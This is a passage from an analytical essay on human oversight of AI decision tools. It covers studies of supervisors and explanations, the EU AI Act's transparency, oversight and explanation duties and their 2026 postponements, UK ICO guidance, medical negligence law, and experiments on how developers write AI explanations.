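Green would also keep human oversight and allow algorithms, so the dispute is mainly about who has to prove what, and when. Green would require an agency to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool.

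Green is right that the test should come before adoption, because an agency that has built its work around a tool has reasons to defend it. Poland took about five years to get rid of its system. But a deployer also needs evidence from after adoption, because an earlier test cannot reveal later changes, such as the fall in rejected warnings among the radiologists who looked for blood clots.

### What supervisors ask for

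Supervisors often say they want to understand the AI better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with groups of three experts in computer science or psychology. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or to focus on borderline cases.

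The participants then described what they needed:

- a clear understanding of their role and tasks
- insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions
- a way to contribute something meaningful
- contact with other supervisors and with the AI.

The tutors and the bone-age radiologists also wanted to know more about how their systems worked. In tests, however, adding explanations to AI advice improved decisions only slightly on average. These findings are compatible because people can want explanations for reasons other than catching errors, such as feeling competent or defending a decision. The workshop participants' wish to know the AI's weaknesses has better support, since they would then know where to spend their 20 minutes. The estate agents who studied how an AI used each feature of an apartment also made better choices about when to rely on it.

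Information about the case may be more valuable than either kind of explanation. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest version of an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists performed better when they had information about the patient that the AI did not have. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. This fits what happened in Allegheny County, where screeners could check the score against the records. A deployer with a limited budget might therefore do more good by showing the patient's history on the same screen as the AI's output than by adding a heatmap.

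The tutors also wanted to know what happened to their comments. The pooled experiments provide some evidence that feedback helps, but it is not conclusive.

Supervisors may enjoy learning from a system, but this could make them worse at supervising it. Several tutors valued the reviews because they learned from the chatbot's answers, which made a dull task more interesting. Faas and colleagues point out that this also makes the tutors' judgement depend on the system they are supposed to judge. A tutor who has picked up ideas about good hints from the chatbot will find it harder to notice when its hints are bad.

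## What the law requires a deployer to be told, and what developers supply

The screeners, radiologists and tutors in these studies could learn about their AI systems only from what somebody had chosen to show them. The EU's AI Act will require developers, which it calls "providers", to supply some of this information for high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because of how people use it, for example to rank job applicants or assess borrowers (Annex III), or because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). The second group will usually include a tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans.

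### What the developer must tell the deployer

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It calls for "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", meaning one that lets the developer and the deployer meet their other obligations. The amount required therefore depends on what the deployer has to do with the system, and Article 13 doesn't specify it.

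The developer must also supply instructions for use. These must always state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe human oversight measures, including any technical aids to interpreting outputs, and practical matters such as maintenance. The developer must include some other items only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", such as the system's performance on particular groups of people, information that helps deployers interpret its outputs, and its technical ability to supply information that explains those outputs.

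The developer must therefore warn deployers that the bleed detector often misses bleeds after surgery. The developer would also have to describe any heatmaps meant to help radiologists interpret the detector's outputs, but Article 13 doesn't clearly require the tool to have them. The evidence supports giving the warning priority, since heatmaps have helped only in some tasks. If a tool cannot produce explanations, the developer could argue that the conditional items don't apply, and a deployer could reply that such a tool isn't transparent enough to begin with.

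Article 13 requires the instructions to be concise, complete and comprehensible to deployers. A hospital group with its own engineers and a small clinic may buy the same tool, and the article does not specify whether the developer must write for the less expert buyer.

### What the supervisor must be able to do

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system has to enable its supervisors to:

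- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, using the tools available
- disregard or override an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A supervisor's expertise could count as part of the context, but that part of Article 14 doesn't mention it.

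A supervisor can have all these abilities and still miss most errors. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring results, as Gaube and colleagues do when they judge oversight by whether harm decreases. However, Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors and prescribes no test.

The EU AI Act is much more exact about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, rather than requiring more explanation of the match. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

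Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The article doesn't specify whether the competence has to be in the field, in AI or in the particular system. The word "necessary" suggests this depends on the task, so a clinic where nobody can read a head scan probably couldn't comply by buying a tool with better explanations. "Support" could include enough time per case, which the Polish clerks lacked, but deployers remain free to organise their own resources.

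Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart may show who has authority, but it is little evidence of their competence.

A firm can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

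### AI literacy

Article 4 most directly ties a duty to what staff already know. It covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and originally required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Firms must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking into account each person's technical knowledge, experience, education and training. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

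The stated reason is that the old duty burdened firms, especially small ones. A deployer that runs a suitable course may now comply with Article 4 even if its supervisors learn little. For a high-risk system, the deployer will still have to meet Article 26's stricter standard of necessary competence.

### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to ask a deployer to explain certain decisions that affect them. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

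This doesn't clearly require an account of how the model reached its output. An applicant might learn that a score counted for half the decision without learning what lowered the score. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision, which would require more.

A patient whose bleed the detector missed will usually have no claim under Article 86, because medical devices come under Annex I.

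### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus also postponed most of these duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Applies since February 2025, in its weaker form since July 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, Annex III uses | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, Annex I products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
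| Article 86, explanations to affected people | Not postponed, but of doubtful practical effect |

The law firm Reed Smith notes that enforcement of the AI literacy duty began on 2 August 2026.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation, and the Omnibus did not change that. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, systems already on the market when those rules begin come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, someone refused a loan today with the help of an existing system probably can't rely on Article 86.

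The exemption for older systems could last for years, because it covers every unit of the same type and model. If a bleed detector first goes on sale in July 2028, a private hospital could buy one in 2031 without the developer having to meet Article 13, provided the design hasn't changed significantly. Medical device law would still require some instructions. For systems intended for public authorities, developers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

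The duties for medical devices may also be reduced. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for Annex I products such as medical devices. It can do so where product safety law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which requirements. It can't use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Article 26.

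The Act lists what human supervisors must be able to do and provides for fines, so McClune (2026) is too sweeping in complaining, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says how to carry out or enforce human oversight. But the complaint fairly describes a deployer's position until the Commission finishes its guidelines on Articles 13, 14 and 26.

### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more practical advice on choosing explanations. In its *Task 1*, an organisation chooses explanations before it designs or buys a system. The organisation starts with two kinds that nearly every case needs. The rationale explanation covers why the system reached a decision, and the responsibility explanation covers who is accountable for it. The organisation then considers its sector, the system's use and the possible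 impact on people.

For software that filters job applications, the ICO adds a fairness explanation, because past discrimination may have shaped the training data. An applicant may also want to know which data the system used. For a tool that helps a radiologist find cancer, the priority is a safety and performance explanation, which covers how accurate, secure and reliable the system is and how it was tested. The ICO counts this information as an explanation even though it doesn't include reasons for an output.

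The ICO's guidance also calls for deeper explanation when the stakes are higher. Software that sorts complaints for a luxury goods shop needs much less explanation than software that sorts patients in critical care. This partly matches the rule for the amount of detail, because a more harmful error justifies more explanation, but the ICO's test omits how often the system errs and how long the explanation takes to read.

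The ICO's guidance is mainly for organisations that must explain decisions to the people affected. It says that an accurate rationale will support a radiologist's judgement, but its method for choosing explanations doesn't distinguish an experienced radiologist from a trainee. The ICO acknowledges that the choice "is not an exact science" and asks organisations to record their reasons.

### Negligence and opaque systems

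A hospital or doctor can also be liable for negligence. In English law, a doctor has to meet the standard of an ordinary skilled doctor in the same field. In *Bolam* (1957), the court held that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis, so courts can reject a professional consensus that lacks one. Both cases rest on weighing risk, possible harm, the burden of precautions and social benefit. This resembles Hand's test, but English courts don't treat it as a formula.

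*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) considers whether a doctor is negligent for not following a system that outperforms the average physician. Some legal scholars have argued that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use such systems. Berz argues that better statistical performance is not enough, because the legal standard depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. A system's opacity does not change the standard of reasonable care, but it affects what a doctor must do to meet it.

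Berz proposes two stages of transparency. Before adopting a tool, a hospital needs information to judge it ("pre-deployment transparency"). Once the tool is in use, doctors need help interpreting each output ("post-deployment interpretability"). A doctor has a duty to use or rely on AI only if the institution has endorsed it and there is enough transparency for an informed judgement about the patient. This moves part of the burden of justification from the doctor to the people who design, approve and endorse the system.

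The first stage has good support. A hospital that knows how a tool performs on different groups can avoid using it on those where it performs badly, and Berz is right that a good average may hide harm to minorities. The second stage is harder to defend if the aim is to reduce harm. Heatmaps have often added little to the prediction, so an explanation could make a doctor's reliance more reasonable in law without making the patient safer. A doctor could also escape liability for ignoring an opaque tool that would have saved the patient.

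*Bolitho* limits that second problem. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999) as a case in which a court examined a failure to use available diagnostic technology. The risk was small, but the possible harm was so serious that not referring the patient was logically indefensible. If a tool's benefit became clear enough, a court might likewise reject a professional consensus against using it.

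Opacity also affects what a patient can prove. The patient must show that the doctor was careless and that this caused the injury, but the hospital and the developer hold most of the evidence. Berz argues that existing case law lets courts draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. A hospital therefore has good reason to record what the tool displayed and why the radiologist followed or overruled it, even if the record never helps anyone catch an error. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be far too short, since a claim may come years after the scan.

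English law on medical consent is clearer about how much information to give. A doctor must tell the patient about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant, so the content depends on what the recipient needs. Article 13 does this only indirectly, by referring to "appropriate" transparency.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to adapt national fault-based liability rules to AI. In the preamble, the Commission assumed that cases where a person acts on AI advice pose no special difficulty. Berz disagrees, because a doctor can't easily question a system whose errors come from hidden statistical patterns. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so negligence claims in the EU still depend on national law.

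### What developers write under an explanation policy

Transparency rules rely on developers to produce explanations that other people can use. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether developers do this in two experiments with 194 graduate students on a course about building machine-learning products. The students were a reasonable stand-in for early-career developers, since 63% of those on the course had data science experience and 51% had worked in software engineering in some form. They had been taught about explainability for several hours, mostly about technical methods.

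The students had about eight hours to write explanations for a hypothetical device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it at mobile clinics or in patients' homes. The device grades an eye image from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). Each student wrote a general explanation of the system, such as a handbook, and an explanation of a single diagnosis, such as a handout.

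#### Changing the wording

The first experiment randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of a policy. Half the versions had a single sentence requiring plain-language documentation, adapted from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The others added a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either collaboration between people and AI or the dignity of individuals, and some versions stated no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, which didn't affect their grades.

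The policy's wording made little difference to what the students wrote. Most reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, and few named the organisation responsible for the system, although every version required this. Nahar and colleagues found no effect from the stated purpose. The students seem to have written what came naturally, and they often claimed to have complied when they plainly hadn't.

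Of the explanations of single diagnoses, 98% used a standard software tool to mark parts of the eye image, often with no description of what the marks meant. More than half of the general explanations included technical material such as a confusion matrix, a table that counts a model's right and wrong answers by category. One student supplied only the numerical scores for the top row of pixels.

#### Enforcing the policy

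In the second experiment, 70 students from the next semester all got the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. The researchers also told them to write the handbook for nurses and the handout for patients.

Compliance rose on most of the requirements. For example, more students described the system's limitations and explained how to report misuse. Still, only 47% gave a proper way to report misuse or harm, and only 20% stated which personal data the system had used.

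The explanations hardly became easier to understand. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 86% in the second. So did 84% of the handbooks for nurses in the second experiment. Some handouts also used unexplained medical terms, such as "neovascularization".

Enforcement clearly improved one aspect of quality, how well explanations fitted the way people would use the device. For example, a good handbook might tell nurses which groups of patients need extra caution, and a good handout tells patients what to do next. In the second experiment, 24% of handbooks failed on this point, compared with 79% of handouts. Requirements about limitations and reporting had made students think beyond the model, even when they aimed only to comply.

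#### How far the results go

The six policy versions in the first experiment can be compared fairly because the researchers assigned them at random. The effect of enforcement is less certain because the second group took the course in a different semester and knew who their readers were, which may account for some of the improvement.

The students had no access to clinicians, whereas a medical device company would have experts and regulatory consultants. The results therefore apply best to ordinary software teams that have little guidance beyond a written AI policy.

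More importantly, no nurse or patient read the explanations. The researchers judged them with a detailed scoring guide, after interviewing clinicians, regulators and patients. Two raters agreed closely on a sample, which shows that they applied the guide consistently, but not that patients would have been confused. This matters little for the many obvious failures, such as a handout of unexplained numbers. For the borderline cases, only a test on readers could show whether the explanations confuse people.

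The policy required an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users, which the researchers checked with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, based on syllables per word and words per sentence. Only four handouts passed, and no student passed on both documents. The researchers praised one handout that named the disease, described how it could cause blindness, and ended with "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." This summary scores at about an eleventh-grade level on the same formula, mainly because of words like "proliferative" and "retinopathy". A patient could still easily act on it, while a handout that used short words but left out the next step might pass and be useless.

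### Testing explanations on their readers

An inspector can easily check that a document has a section on limitations, but would find it much harder to check that a nurse understands it. Developers who face such inspections have a reason to add the section but little reason to test whether users understand it. Articles 13 and 14 could have the same effect if regulators check only that the instructions contain every required item.

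Asking developers for evidence may not be enough either. The detailed policy told students to show that their documentation was effective for its purpose, but most still wrote for people like themselves. Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers suggest specific methods, such as user interviews and controlled experiments, and define adequate evidence. They also recommend teaching developers the way medical schools teach students, who practise explaining diagnoses to actors playing patients.

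A developer could test the general information that Article 13 requires by giving the handbook to ten nurses and asking them which patients the device often gets wrong and what they would do about an unclear image. For the handout, it could ask patients what the result means and what they should do next. At half an hour each, ten readers would take five hours, less than each student had for writing. Clinicians who spoke to Nahar and colleagues wanted less information than even the best handouts contained, so the test might also shorten the document.

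Article 14 needs a harder test than whether supervisors understand an explanation, because they can understand it and still miss the error, as happened in the apartment experiments. A developer or deployer would have to measure how often supervisors catch the system's errors and how often they override correct outputs, both with and without the explanation. The results would apply only to supervisors with similar expertise, so a developer that tested its tool on specialists would need to repeat the test before selling it to clinics staffed by general doctors.
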